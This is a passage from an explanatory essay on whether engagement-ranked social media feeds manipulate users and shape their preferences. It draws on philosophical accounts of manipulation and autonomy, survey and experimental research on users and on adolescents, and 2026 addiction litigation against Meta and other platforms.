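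Klenk also finds it strange that manipulation should depend on whether the victim notices. If a car salesman flatters a buyer and the buyer sees through it, Susser and colleagues have to say that the salesman only tried to manipulate him. Klenk thinks this view puts too much responsibility on victims and encourages governments to educate the public when they should restrain manipulators.

Susser and colleagues have a good answer about Zaire. They say that knowing one is a target isn't enough; one must also understand who is responsible, what methods they are using and why. Zaire knows that companies want to sell prams, but she may not know which of her worries a particular advertisement plays on. Marianne is a harder case, because she seems to understand both the method and the motive.

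On Klenk's account, someone manipulates a person if he aims to make her do, think or feel something and doesn't care whether his method shows her any reasons for it. The method may still happen to give her excellent reasons, so a politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes is manipulating people. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) applies this account to YouTube, where the system picks videos because they serve its goal, not in order to show viewers a reason to watch.

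This definition covers a great deal. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children, and suspects that they are often right to. A DJ who plays whatever fills the dance floor seems to count too. If feeds, parents and DJs all manipulate people, manipulation can't be the difference that defeats the parity argument. Klenk could reply that indifference to reasons matters more in some situations than in others. Ines needs reasons for deciding that crime should determine her vote, whereas nobody needs a reason to dance. Parents also start explaining themselves as their children grow up, but users never get an explanation from a feed ranked purely by engagement. This reply is convincing, but it now depends mostly on a judgement about when people need reasons. It is also weaker against platforms that rank partly by asking users whether a post was worth their time.

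Someone manipulated by a feed may still be autonomous. *Autonomy and online manipulation* (Klenk and Hancock, 2019) describes Cordula, who uses an app called Breakthrough. The app reminds her of her goals, points out how other people's expectations have influenced them, and encourages her to reconsider. She drops several old friends, starts training for a triathlon, and fully endorses the change. Klenk and Hancock think the app has manipulated her but she is still autonomous.

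The example is not very persuasive, because Breakthrough works largely by showing Cordula reasons, which hardly seems to count as manipulation on Klenk's own definition. But Klenk and Hancock also argue that we can always ask how someone came to endorse a desire, and then how she came to accept her grounds for endorsing it. Manipulation could have occurred at any of these steps, and a theory that required every step to be free of it would leave almost nobody autonomous. They conclude that researchers must test whether online manipulation reduces autonomy rather than assume that it does.

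### Manipulation without a manipulator

Graff objects that standard accounts of manipulation require an intention, which ranking systems often lack. He returns to Alice, who is insecure because of party photographs. This time her friend Brandon happens to invite her to the concert, and she says yes for the same poor reasons as before. Brandon hasn't manipulated her, because he had no idea how she was feeling. So manipulation takes more than a bad effect on her thinking, and most philosophers add that the manipulator must intend that effect.

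With a feed, it is hard to say who has that intention. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions beyond those of its members. A company's public statements are poor evidence of what it intends because it controls them so carefully. Its employees may each have foreseen no harm, even if the company as a whole could have. Few people would want to base an argument on the algorithm having intentions of its own.

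This is a serious problem for Susser and colleagues. They could reply that a company intends to keep people watching if it tests ten versions of a feed and chooses the one people watch longest. That is true, but intending to keep people watching is different from intending to exploit their weaknesses without their noticing. The reply works better if the company has learned that a version succeeds by exploiting weaknesses and keeps it anyway.

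Klenk's later account has a stronger reply, because it replaces intention with function. If a website makes it hard to cancel a subscription, the purpose of locking customers in explains the design, whatever any designer was thinking. Likewise, a recommender system can have the function of keeping people watching. Graff discusses a similar proposal by the philosopher Jessica Pepp and her colleagues, that an influence is manipulative only if its tendency to have a certain effect partly explains why it occurs. Brandon would have sent his message however Alice felt, but the feed showed her an advertisement for concert tickets because people who feel as she did tend to click on it.

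Graff thinks this is progress, but he objects that nobody can explain most individual outputs of a neural network. His objection matters if we want to know whether one particular video was manipulative, but it matters less for judging the feed as a whole, since the goal engineers trained it for explains the general pattern.

He avoids the question by proposing that harmful online influence is a kind of negligence. An influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. Similarly, a housing company is at fault if its badly maintained building collapses on the tenants, whatever the company intended. The table applies the three accounts to cases in which someone influences a woman's choices.

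| Case | Susser and colleagues: manipulation? | Klenk: manipulation? | Graff: wrongful risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her father openly makes her feel guilty so that she will cancel a trip | No, because she can see what he is doing | Yes | Perhaps, if he could foresee that guilt would override her plans |
| A friend's invitation happens to reach her when she feels insecure | No | No, if he is simply telling her about a concert she might enjoy | No, because he could not foresee the effect |
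| A feed has learned to show her frightening videos at midnight | Only if someone intended it and she could not easily notice | Yes | Yes, if the company could have foreseen and avoided the risk |

The philosophers Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen object that accounts like Graff's assume that people would have chosen autonomously without the influence. Often they wouldn't have, since hunger, weather and chance remarks affect everyone's decisions. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a feed need only make people substantially less autonomous. He admits that this requires people to be generally better placed to govern themselves when they are away from feeds. So his account still depends on a comparison with friends and television, and on his claim that feeds target individual weaknesses in a way that everyday life does not. That claim is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it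 well.

Graff also judges the company rather than the preference. He points out that exposing people to asbestos is wrong even if we can't show that it gave any particular person cancer. Similarly, a platform may have recklessly risked Ines's autonomy while learning what would keep her watching, even if her love of singing is entirely her own.

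## Does it matter how much users know about and control their feeds?

If Susser and colleagues are right that manipulation must be covert, whether a feed manipulates Ines depends partly on what she knows about it. She may not realize that a platform selects what she sees, or she may know this but not what the company wants its ranking to increase. Even if she knows that the feed favours videos she will watch for longer, she may not know why it showed her a particular video. And she may understand the feed thoroughly without noticing how her tastes have changed.

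### What users know

Early research found that some people didn't know platforms selected the posts they saw. In an August 2020 survey of 1,010 American adults, reported by Nieman Lab, 58% knew that an algorithm picked stories for Facebook users, while 23% thought journalists employed by Facebook did. According to *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), later research examined how people's beliefs about feeds differ from how feeds actually work.

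Many people may still be unaware of the selection while they scroll. In 2025, Euroconsumers surveyed people aged 12 to 17 in five European countries, and the Lisbon Council reports that 42% said they didn't notice algorithms shaping their feeds. Not noticing is different from not knowing, since a teenager might be able to explain how TikTok picks videos and still forget about it while watching. If she sees videos of ten muggings in a week and doesn't think about why, she may well treat them as a fair sample of her city.

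People can also know that a system ranks their videos without knowing what it learns from. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a survey in which 44% of YouTube users did not know that the "Not interested" button was supposed to influence their recommendations. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 53% of American Facebook users said they didn't understand well why some posts appeared in their feeds and others didn't (reported in Fortune, 2018). A general question like this reveals less than one about a specific button, because someone could have claimed to understand very well while believing that Facebook ranked posts by quality.

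Some platforms now attach a short explanation to individual posts. Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues collected screenshots and descriptions of these explanations from 515 American adults for *Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues* (2025). Most of the explanations mentioned the user's own behaviour, the behaviour of people in their network, or sponsorship. Wu, Liu and colleagues object in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2026) that such explanations name only broad categories and don't show how much each one counted. For example, "Because you watched similar videos" would be true of almost everything in Ines's feed. Some users don't know that platforms offer explanations, according to *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025).

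Surveying people about how a feed has changed them is harder, because they can't report a change they haven't noticed. Questions about time come closest. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 67% of adults think they sometimes spend too long on their devices, and that 40% say this happens most days. But lost time is easier to notice than a change in taste. Ines can see from the clock that she has stayed up until one. To see that her taste has changed, she has to remember what she used to like, and to know that the feed changed it, she has to know what she would like now without the feed.

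### Knowing more and doing less

People who understand feeds don't necessarily do more about them. *When knowing more means doing less* describes a May 2025 survey of 348 Americans aged 18 to 25. Those who knew more about algorithms thought social media content was less reliable (a correlation of −0.40), but they were less inclined to act against misinformation (−0.23). The article suggests that they have "algorithmic cynicism", a belief that nothing they do will make any difference.

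However, the survey didn't measure cynicism, and it can't show that knowledge caused the inaction. Some of these people may have had a better reason than cynicism for doing nothing. One of the survey's examples of acting against misinformation was commenting on a post to warn others. If a feed rewards comments, someone who understands it has good reason not to comment. The nurse who corrected a post about measles might stop once she learned that her replies were bringing her more such posts. This wouldn't explain reluctance to report a post to the platform, which the survey also counted as action.

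### Behaving for the algorithm

The nurse would be doing what Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, call "strategization". People strategize when they change how they respond to one item in order to influence what the system recommends later. In the researchers' model, U(Z, B) is what a user gets from responding to item Z with behaviour B. A naive user chooses whatever behaviour gives the highest U at the time. A strategic user instead maximizes the expected value of

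U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T),

where T is the number of items she will see, and she believes that the later items depend on how she responds to the earlier ones.

Suppose a cat video is worth 3 to Ines if she watches it and 0 if she skips it. She believes that watching it will fill her feed with cat videos worth 1 each, while skipping it will keep the feed varied, with videos worth 2 each. If she plans to leave after two more videos, watching gives her 3 + 2 = 5 and skipping gives her 4, so she watches. If she expects to see ten more, watching gives her 13 and skipping gives her 20, so she skips a video she would have enjoyed, and a platform that takes the skip as a sign that she dislikes cat videos is wrong.

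To test whether people behave like this, Cen and colleagues built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 participants over two five-minute sessions. They told about half that the system would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and the others that it was learning what the general population liked. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no such information. In fact, the player picked songs at random in both sessions, so people's behaviour couldn't affect what they heard.

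Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls. They also spent less time on each song, apparently giving up some listening to teach the system more. Those told that likes counted gave 11.7 likes and dislikes on average, compared with 6.4 among those told that listening time counted. People over 35 adapted too but relied more on likes and clicks, while younger people skipped more.

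The participants may just have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. But Cen and colleagues point out that people who expected recommendations clicked more on controls that the instructions never mentioned. This is a good reply for the effect of expecting recommendations, though it is less convincing for the effect of the information about likes and listening time. That information had no clearly greater effect on people who expected recommendations than on those who didn't, and the second group had nothing to gain by training the system. They may have been following habits from other apps, as Cen and colleagues suggest, or trying to please the researchers.

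In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described strategizing on their own apps, and 28% did not. These figures are rough. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the standard deviation of the 47% figure was 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategizing, which may have prompted people to report it.

The answers show that people can exercise agency by adapting to a feed. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they loved the band and wanted to hear more punk. Similarly, if Ines skips a headline about an actress because she doesn't want to be someone who reads such things, she is acting on a second-order desire. Behaviour can therefore express second-order desires, but a system that records only the skip can't detect the desire behind it.

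Trying to control a feed is also a lot of work. One participant leaves the room while videos they dislike are playing, so that YouTube can't learn their preferences. Another keeps several YouTube accounts so that links from friends won't affect their recommendations, and a third gets nervous when a friend with different tastes searches for music on their phone. People like this can't watch something without thinking about how it will affect their recommendations, and they have to guess at rules that the company can change without telling them. *How User Understandings of Algorithmic Governance Serve to Extend the Power* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a talk in which Nadia Urban argued that people who learn to use an algorithm for their own ends are also conditioned by it. It's also unclear whether strategizing gets people better recommendations, since Cen and colleagues didn't test this.

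### What a feed can teach people about themselves

Brown thinks that authenticity requires understanding oneself as well as acting on desires one endorses, and that people get much of this understanding from others. For example, a mother might ask a brash son who wants to be an oncologist how he would feel about breaking bad news several times a month. Brown argues that a feed can prompt such questions too, as it did for Hao and for Ellie House.

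The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to "listening to algorithms" about one's own mind. Algorithms generalize from groups, Doyle says, whereas it is up to each person what she believes, wants and intends. His example is the Amazon Halo, a wristband that estimated its wearer's mood from her tone of voice. It would be strange for her to announce that she was angry on the basis of the wristband's reading. Brown replies that Hao and House didn't defer to a feed in this way. The recommendations they received prompted a question, which they then answered for themselves. Brown also thinks it is reasonable to learn from people who resemble us. For example, someone deciding whether to have a child may sensibly ask how people like her have found parenthood.

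That defence depends on the resemblance being real. Hao might see posts aimed at LGBTQ+ people only because he lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood where many LGBTQ+ people live. Mistaking this for a real resemblance does him little harm, since he already knows that he is bisexual. If Farah's posts also reflect only where she lives, the same mistake could harm her more, because it leads her to see less of her conservative relatives. Brown concludes that a useful explanation must define "similar users" and specify how much weight behaviour and location each have.

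Even a correct explanation of a feed could mislead people, because their behaviour depends partly on what the feed has offered them. In the throat-singing example, singing made up 88% of Ines's feed by the sixth day, though her taste had barely changed. If she had asked why, she could accurately have been told that she watched a lot of singing. She might have concluded that she was already a devoted fan, and become one as a result.

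### Do people use the controls?

Users can sometimes tell a platform what they want, rather than leaving it to infer this from their behaviour. In Euroconsumers' survey, 68% of the teenagers wanted more control over their feeds. But Ofcom found that only 26% of people had ever used content controls, which let them reduce the amount of sensitive material they see. Of those who knew about the controls but didn't use them, 26% said they didn't have time, 14% found them too complex and 10% couldn't find them.

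Broader questions produce much higher figures. In *Forced Feed 2026* (2026), a British survey by the campaign group Cybersmile, half of respondents had tried to change their algorithm after seeing harmful or unwanted content. The consultancy MTM puts the share of regular users who have done something to manage their feeds at 94%, according to Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat*. These higher figures may partly reflect simple actions such as unfollowing someone, which is easier than finding a settings menu.

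People also tend to keep the setting they start with. About three-quarters of the participants in the experiment on X had been using its default feed. Ofcom's *Behavioural insights to empower social media users* (2024) describes two experiments on a mock platform, where people could choose between seeing all types of content and a setting that reduced sensitive content. The design of the choice affected what they picked, and they rarely changed it. When the researchers invited them to review their choice after browsing, people whom a default had steered away from the reduced setting were no more likely to switch than people who had chosen without a default.

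A control may have little effect on a feed even if people use it. X's formula penalizes posts that a user is likely to mark "not interested", so pressing that button on a rude post about carbonara should push similar posts down. How far they fall depends on how heavily the formula weights that prediction and which posts the system considers similar. A company could display such a button prominently but give it almost no weight. Researchers could test a button by asking a random group of users to press it on every gambling video they see for two weeks while others scroll past, then counting the gambling videos in both groups' feeds.

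Asking users whether they are satisfied would not be a good test. In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed people identical posts from a fictional platform and offered half of them a filter for toxic political content. Those offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform. People who chose it rated the posts as more hostile than similar people without the option did, perhaps because they expected the filter to remove more.

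### Asking in words

Platforms have recently begun to let people say what they want to see. In January 2026, The National (2026) described new controls that Meta and Google were testing or gradually releasing, including Instagram's "Your Algorithm". Threads, Meta's text-based network, introduced "Dear Algo" in February, according to *Social media's next evolution* (2026). Users could publish a post asking for more about podcasts, for example, and Threads would adjust their feeds. Since June, "Your Algo" has let people make such requests privately. They can ask for, say, more baseball and less stressful news, and have the request last one, three or seven days.

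Users can express wishes in words that they can't express through clicks. Ines could ask for fewer crime videos even though she watches every one to the end. But a seven-day limit suits a passing mood better than a lasting wish. She would have to renew her request every week, and if she forgot, the feed would presumably go back to learning from what she watches.

More powerful tools can take more effort to use. Princeton researchers helped develop Bonsai, a tool for building your own feeds on the social network Bluesky. In Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?*, the lead researcher, Omar El Malki, says that some users aren't prepared to plan their feeds so deliberately. Brown accepts that many people see little value in today's controls, but points out that we can't infer from this how they would react to more ambitious ones, such as a recommender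 they could talk to.

Brown also sees a danger in too much control. If House had always told Spotify exactly what she wanted to hear, she probably wouldn't have asked for the playlist labelled "sapphic" that helped prompt her reflection. He suggests a platform could tell people which group's tastes they seem to share and ask whether they want more of the same. They could then decide for themselves without losing the chance of a surprise.

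### Later preferences and earlier ones

Knowing how a feed works helps users most with preferences that rest on beliefs. If Ines knows that her feed favours videos of muggings because people watch them to the end, she can allow for this when she thinks about crime. This knowledge helps much less with her scrolling, which doesn't depend on a mistaken belief. The participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment predicted their own habits fairly accurately and kept them anyway, but time limits did reduce their use. To scroll less, Ines needs a control, such as a time limit, that still works late at night.

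Control over a feed helps people act on their current preferences, wherever those came from. A woman whose feed has taught her to admire a dangerous diet could sincerely type a request for more fasting tips, but that request would be no more independent of the feed than her clicks. An instruction she gave before the feed had much influence on her, or after a few weeks away from it, would be better evidence of what she wants apart from that influence.

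Neither knowledge nor control can change how an existing preference formed. Turning off X's algorithm didn't detectably change people's political attitudes, so giving users a switch now may not undo the feed's earlier effects. But learning how a preference formed can give someone a reason to reconsider it. Christman's test is whether she would have resisted the preference had she seen it forming, and knowing its history may help her find out. She may then drop the preference, or keep it with better grounds for calling it her own.

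A "data diary" designed by Wu and colleagues could help by linking what users do to changes in what the feed recommends. Ines might learn from it that her feed began showing more muggings the week after she watched three of them at midnight. But the diary was part of a mock-up feed that 19 people tried, and it wouldn't record how her own opinions changed. She would also need to be able to trust it. Farah reconsidered her life too, but she relied on a false explanation.

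### Is an unused control a form of consent?

A platform might argue that users agree to their feeds if they could change them but don't. Silence can be a form of consent, but only if people know they are being asked, understand what they are agreeing to, and can refuse without much trouble. If a choir leader asks her singers whether anyone minds moving practice to Sunday, and waits for an answer, those who say nothing have agreed. They wouldn't have agreed if she had posted the question where they were unlikely to see it.

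Many users don't meet these conditions. Some don't know what the buttons do, and others can't find them or never look. Other users may be content with their feeds. One participant in the music experiment wrote that algorithms are a useful tool for making better decisions, and Ines might leave her settings alone because she likes surprises. A platform can't tell these people apart just by seeing that they haven't used a setting. It could find out more by asking everyone to choose, with nothing selected in advance, and asking again some months later.

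But even if Ines explicitly agreed to a personalized feed, that wouldn't settle whether the preferences it gave her are her own. She agreed to let a company select her videos, not to become afraid of crime, and nobody could have told her beforehand that she would. A preference can also be one's own without consent. The niece never agreed to her aunt's plan to sell more wool, but her love of knitting is still her own. Ines's agreement matters more to what she can complain about. If she asked for more true crime, she can hardly object that the company showed it to her, though she can still object if it hid what it knew about the effects.

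## Are adolescents' feed-formed preferences different?

Ines could judge her pride in her late nights by aims she had before she started using her feed, such as doing her job well. A teenager may have few such aims. Suppose Leo is fourteen and has used a video feed since he was nine. Without the feed, he wouldn't play chess, which now takes up most of his weekends. He also wouldn't think school is a waste of time and that he should leave as soon as he can to trade currencies, as several confident young men in his feed say they did. Like Ines, he scrolls until one in the morning and wishes he could stop.

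Leo passes Frankfurt's test because he wants his wish to leave school to guide him. To pass Christman's later test, the wish must fit his sense of who he is over time. But that sense is recent, and he formed it partly from the same videos. Three years ago he planned to be a vet. If he reflects and finds that trading suits him, we learn little about whether his wish is autonomous, because his standards may change again before he is sixteen.

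Some children start using feeds so young that there is hardly an earlier period to compare with. Two teenagers known as S.J. and K.D.B., who sued several platforms, say they began using YouTube as early as age three and the other platforms around age nine, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

None of this shows that Leo's preferences aren't his own. It may be too early to say whether they are, and the same would be true if he had got his ideas from an uncle. Philosophers who write about childhood therefore tend to ask what adults owe someone who is still working out what he wants.

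### Keeping the future open

Joel Feinberg (1980), in *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, argued that children have some rights that adults must hold in trust for them. Leo can't yet exercise his right to choose a career, but someone can violate it now by making sure he has no choice left when he grows up. Feinberg applied this to parents as well as governments, and discussed the Amish families who won the right in 1972 to take their children out of school after eighth grade.

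Under this view, how worrying a preference is depends on which options it removes, so Leo's three preferences need different treatment. Chess removes very few options, while leaving school could remove many and would be hard to undo. The scrolling falls in between, since one bad night does no lasting harm but three years of them might make him fail his exams. A wish to leave school would be just as worrying if he had got it from his uncle rather than his feed.

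Feinberg saw a problem with his own theory. Parents are supposed to prepare a child for the life he will choose, but how they raise him affects what he will choose. Feinberg answered that even a small child already has a temperament and some talents, and that parents who respond to them let him help shape who he becomes, a little more each year. A feed also responds to a child's inclinations, and faster than a parent can, but it responds to whatever holds his attention, which may have little to do with his talents.

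Claudia Mills (2003) argued against Feinberg that nobody can keep every option open. If Leo spends his weekends playing chess, he can't spend them swimming, and a childhood spent sampling everything would leave him good at nothing. She is right, so Feinberg's theory works best as a rule against closing off major options early. Such a rule still allows a boy to narrow his interests because he has found something he loves.

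Tamar Schapiro (1999), in *What Is a Child?*, explains why a child's choices have less authority than an adult's. She compares a child to a society with no constitution. Its members want things, but they have no procedure for making a decision that counts as the society's own. Similarly, a child has strong desires but no settled principles that would make acting on one of them her own decision. Schapiro argues that adults should help the child develop such principles and shouldn't do anything that keeps her dependent.

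Schapiro thinks children do this partly through play, by trying on characters to see which ones they can live with. Leo's plan to trade currencies may be play of this kind, even though he is serious about it. A feed can interfere by showing a child many more videos about whatever he is trying on, which makes it harder for him to move on to something else than it was for children before feeds.

Her account fits small children better than teenagers. Many adults lack settled principles, and some sixteen-year-olds have more of them than their parents. If competence or settled character were all that mattered, we would have to leave those sixteen-year-olds alone or supervise those adults.

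In *On Becoming an Adult* (2013), Andrew Franklin-Hall argues that competence can't fully explain why we treat adults and adolescents differently, and that a person's stage of life matters as well. An adult is already living the life she is entitled to run, so overruling her takes away some of her control over it. A teenager is mostly still preparing for that life, so a limit that ends on a known date leaves nearly all of it for her to run.

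This gives a reason to restrict even a very sensible seventeen-year-old's feed, but the restriction has to help prepare her for adulthood, and it has to end. One can also object that life at seventeen is more than preparation for adulthood. Friendships and first loves matter at the time, whatever comes of them, and a parent who broke one up to improve the girl's exam results would take away something she could never get back. Even a temporary restriction therefore involves a loss, which somebody has to weigh against the benefit.

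### Why teenagers need choices of their own

People learn to run their lives by making some of their own decisions, and they need to make some mistakes while the consequences are still small. If Leo's parents and his government choose everything he watches until he turns eighteen, he will then get the full feed with no practice at choosing for himself.

Amy Mullin (2007), in *Children, Autonomy, and Care*, goes further, arguing that children can already be autonomous about things they care about. They need only a fairly stable concern and some ability to act on it, not a plan for their whole lives. Leo's interest in chess would qualify, but his plan to trade might not if it changes with each month's videos.

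Laura Dekker, a Dutch girl, announced at thirteen that she would sail around the world alone. A court put her under supervision, but she left at fourteen and finished at sixteen. Discussing her case in *Sailing Alone*, Joel Anderson and Rutger Claassen (2012) point out that we seem to owe each teenager a judgement of her own abilities, but also to owe all teenagers the same rules. Dekker could argue her case before judges who had months to consider it. No court could do that for every fourteen-year-old with a phone, so a rule based on a fixed age is hard to avoid.

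Feeds also give teenagers things they need. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 1,316 Americans aged 13 to 17, 80% said social media made them feel more connected to what was going on in their friends' lives, and 67% said it made them feel they had people who could support them through tough times. These answers concern social media as a whole, and a chronological feed of friends' posts would preserve much of this support. It would be less useful for discovering new people. A gay boy in a small town, for example, can't follow other gay teenagers until he knows they exist, and he may not dare to search for them.

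Aaron Mackey of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a legal argument for the same side. In *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* (2026), he objects that the law stops teenagers from receiving recommended posts by other users unless a parent agrees. This argument for non-interference doesn't require a theory of autonomy, since a boy's right to read a pamphlet doesn't depend on how he became interested in it.

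The argument from practice supports some freedoms more than others. Swiping past a video takes a second and has no consequences that Leo can see, so he learns little about choosing even after ten thousand swipes. He would learn more by deciding what his feed should contain, or by setting his own time limit and finding out whether he keeps to it. The argument is therefore a good reason to give teenagers real control of their feeds earlier than most of them get it, but it offers little support for giving them a feed that adapts to every pause.

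### How teenagers differ from adults

In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Performance on tests of memory and reasoning reached adult levels at about 16, but self-restraint and resistance to immediate rewards were still developing after 18. A sixteen-year-old may therefore give a sensible account of how much she wants to scroll but have more trouble stopping than an adult would.

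Younger teenagers also adjust their opinions more readily. In *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence* (2015), Knoll, Blakemore and colleagues asked 563 visitors to London's Science Museum, aged 8 to 59, how risky various activities were. They then showed each person a rating that supposedly came from other people and asked again. People of all ages moved towards the rating they were shown, but older people moved less. Most age groups gave more weight to adults' ratings than to teenagers', but those aged 12 to 14 did the opposite.

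Two studies bear on whether this extends to social media. In *Peer Influence Via Instagram*, Sherman, Dapretto and colleagues (2018) showed Instagram photographs to 61 students aged 13 to 21. Both school pupils and university students were more likely to "like" photographs that seemed to have many likes, so the effect doesn't end at 18. In *Youths' Sensitivity to Social Media Feedback*, da Silva Pinho and colleagues (2024) analysed real Instagram posts and found that likes affected young people's posting more than adults'. That looks like reinforcement, though it concerns what teenagers post rather than what they enjoy watching.

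The best-known study of how often adolescents check social media is *Association of Habitual Checking Behaviors on Social Media With Longitudinal Functional Brain Development* (Maza, Telzer and colleagues, 2023). It followed 169 pupils from rural North Carolina for three years, starting when they were about 12 or 13. At the start, the pupils reported how often they checked Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. Once a year, most of them had their brains scanned while they anticipated that they might see a happy or an angry face. Over the years, several regions involved in reward and control became more responsive to this anticipation in pupils who checked at least 15 times a day, and less responsive in those who checked less than once a day.

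This may mean that frequent checking makes teenagers more sensitive to social feedback. But the two groups already differed at the first scan, and children who were going to become more sensitive anyway may have liked checking more. The researchers measured checking only once and didn't compare types of feed. A stronger response to a face is also different from a preference for anything in particular.

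### Evidence about mental health

Most research on teenagers and social media measures how teenagers feel. Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022), in *Windows of Developmental Sensitivity to Social Media*, followed 17,409 British people aged 10 to 21. They compared each person with their own average, which removes stable differences between people. Using social media more than usual predicted slightly lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both sexes at 19. Lower life satisfaction also predicted more use a year later, at every age.

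Newer studies disagree about whether time spent on social media does harm. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata et al., 2025) followed 11,876 American children for three years from age nine or ten. Children whose use rose above their own average tended to report slightly more symptoms of depression a year later, but symptoms did not predict later use. Cheng et al. (2025) followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in Greater Manchester over three school years and found no sign that more time on social media led to more anxiety or depression. *Social Media Use and Well-Being Across Adolescent Development* (Singh et al., 2026) examined 100,991 Australian pupils. Moderate users generally had the best well-being, and the oldest boys who used no social media were more likely to have low well-being than boys of the same age who used it most.

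Compulsive use may matter more than time spent. For *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors* (2025), Xiao and colleagues followed 4,285 American children for four years and asked, for example, whether they had tried to use social media less and couldn't. Nearly a third reported increasingly compulsive use as they got older, and they had about twice the risk of suicidal behaviour of those who reported little. Total screen time at the start of the study didn't predict a higher risk. Distress may itself make children lose control of their phone use, so the study doesn't show that compulsive use causes suicidal behaviour. But its questions are more relevant to autonomy than hours of use are, because they are about a conflict between what a child does and what she wants to do.

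### Evidence about preferences

Even excellent evidence about depression wouldn't tell us whether feeds form teenagers' preferences, because a feed could make Leo miserable without changing what he wants, or give him a foolish ambition that makes him happy. Studies of how feeds affect teenagers' preferences are much rarer. None of the studies above randomly gave teenagers different feeds and then measured their tastes or ambitions, as the experiment on X did with adults' politics.

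Many teenagers evidently have the same conflict as Ines and want to use their phones less. In a Pew survey published in 2025, 45% said they spent too much time on social media, up from 36% in 2022, and 44% said they had cut back.

An internal Meta study looked more directly at what a feed shows. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company had surveyed 1,149 teenagers about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then checked what they had seen. Posts focused on bodies and dieting made up 10.5% of what the most dissatisfied group saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. Instagram may have caused these teenagers' worry, or they may have looked for such posts because they were already worried. Either way, Instagram was showing more of these posts to the teenagers most likely to be hurt by them.

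There is some evidence that preferences formed at this age last, though none of it comes from feeds. Holbrook and Schindler (1989) played 28 hit songs from several decades to 108 people, who on average preferred the songs that had been popular when they were about 24. Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach (2023) found in American voting data that political events have the most lasting influence on people aged about 14 to 24. If feeds work similarly, a year of frightening crime videos might affect Leo's votes for longer than Ines's. This is a guess, and teenagers also drop many of their enthusiasms.

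### The addiction trials

American courts have had to decide about harm without waiting for better studies. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Hers was the first of thousands of similar lawsuits to reach a verdict. The judge rejected the companies' request to overturn it, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported in June. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

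The second Los Angeles trial, over the claims of S.J. and K.D.B., never got past jury selection. TikTok and YouTube had already settled. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. on 30 October, and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled the following Monday (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Los Angeles still has only one jury verdict of this kind, and it is under appeal.

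In March, a jury in New Mexico's case against Meta ordered the company to pay $375 million after finding that it had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million, comparing the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that he also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month and ordered Meta to post warnings and hide like counts on minors' accounts unless a parent objects. The order set no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal.

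Biedscheid did not restrict recommendations, autoplay or infinite scroll. He reasoned that Meta's competitors use them too, so restricting only Meta would harm the company. That may be fair to Meta, but these are the features most likely to form a preference. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that it is unclear which features do the most harm. She said the evidence that each one does harm will look weaker when researchers test the features separately, because the combination is what matters.

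Also in August, Meta reached a settlement worth up to $18 billion with nearly every American state. The settlement still needed a court's approval, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026). Its terms limit teenagers to two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, unless a parent lifts that limit, and lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m. The apps must also interrupt them after 15 minutes of continuous use. By contrast, teenagers get a chronological feed only if they ask for one, according to ABC News' *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026), although the privacy group EPIC says parents can require it.

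These limits would help Leo scroll less, but they would do much less about his plan to leave school. In two hours he could still watch 240 half-minute videos, all of them featuring currency traders. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, made a similar point to the Associated Press, saying that limiting cigarettes to two hours a day would leave them just as bad.

### Do the verdicts outrun the science?

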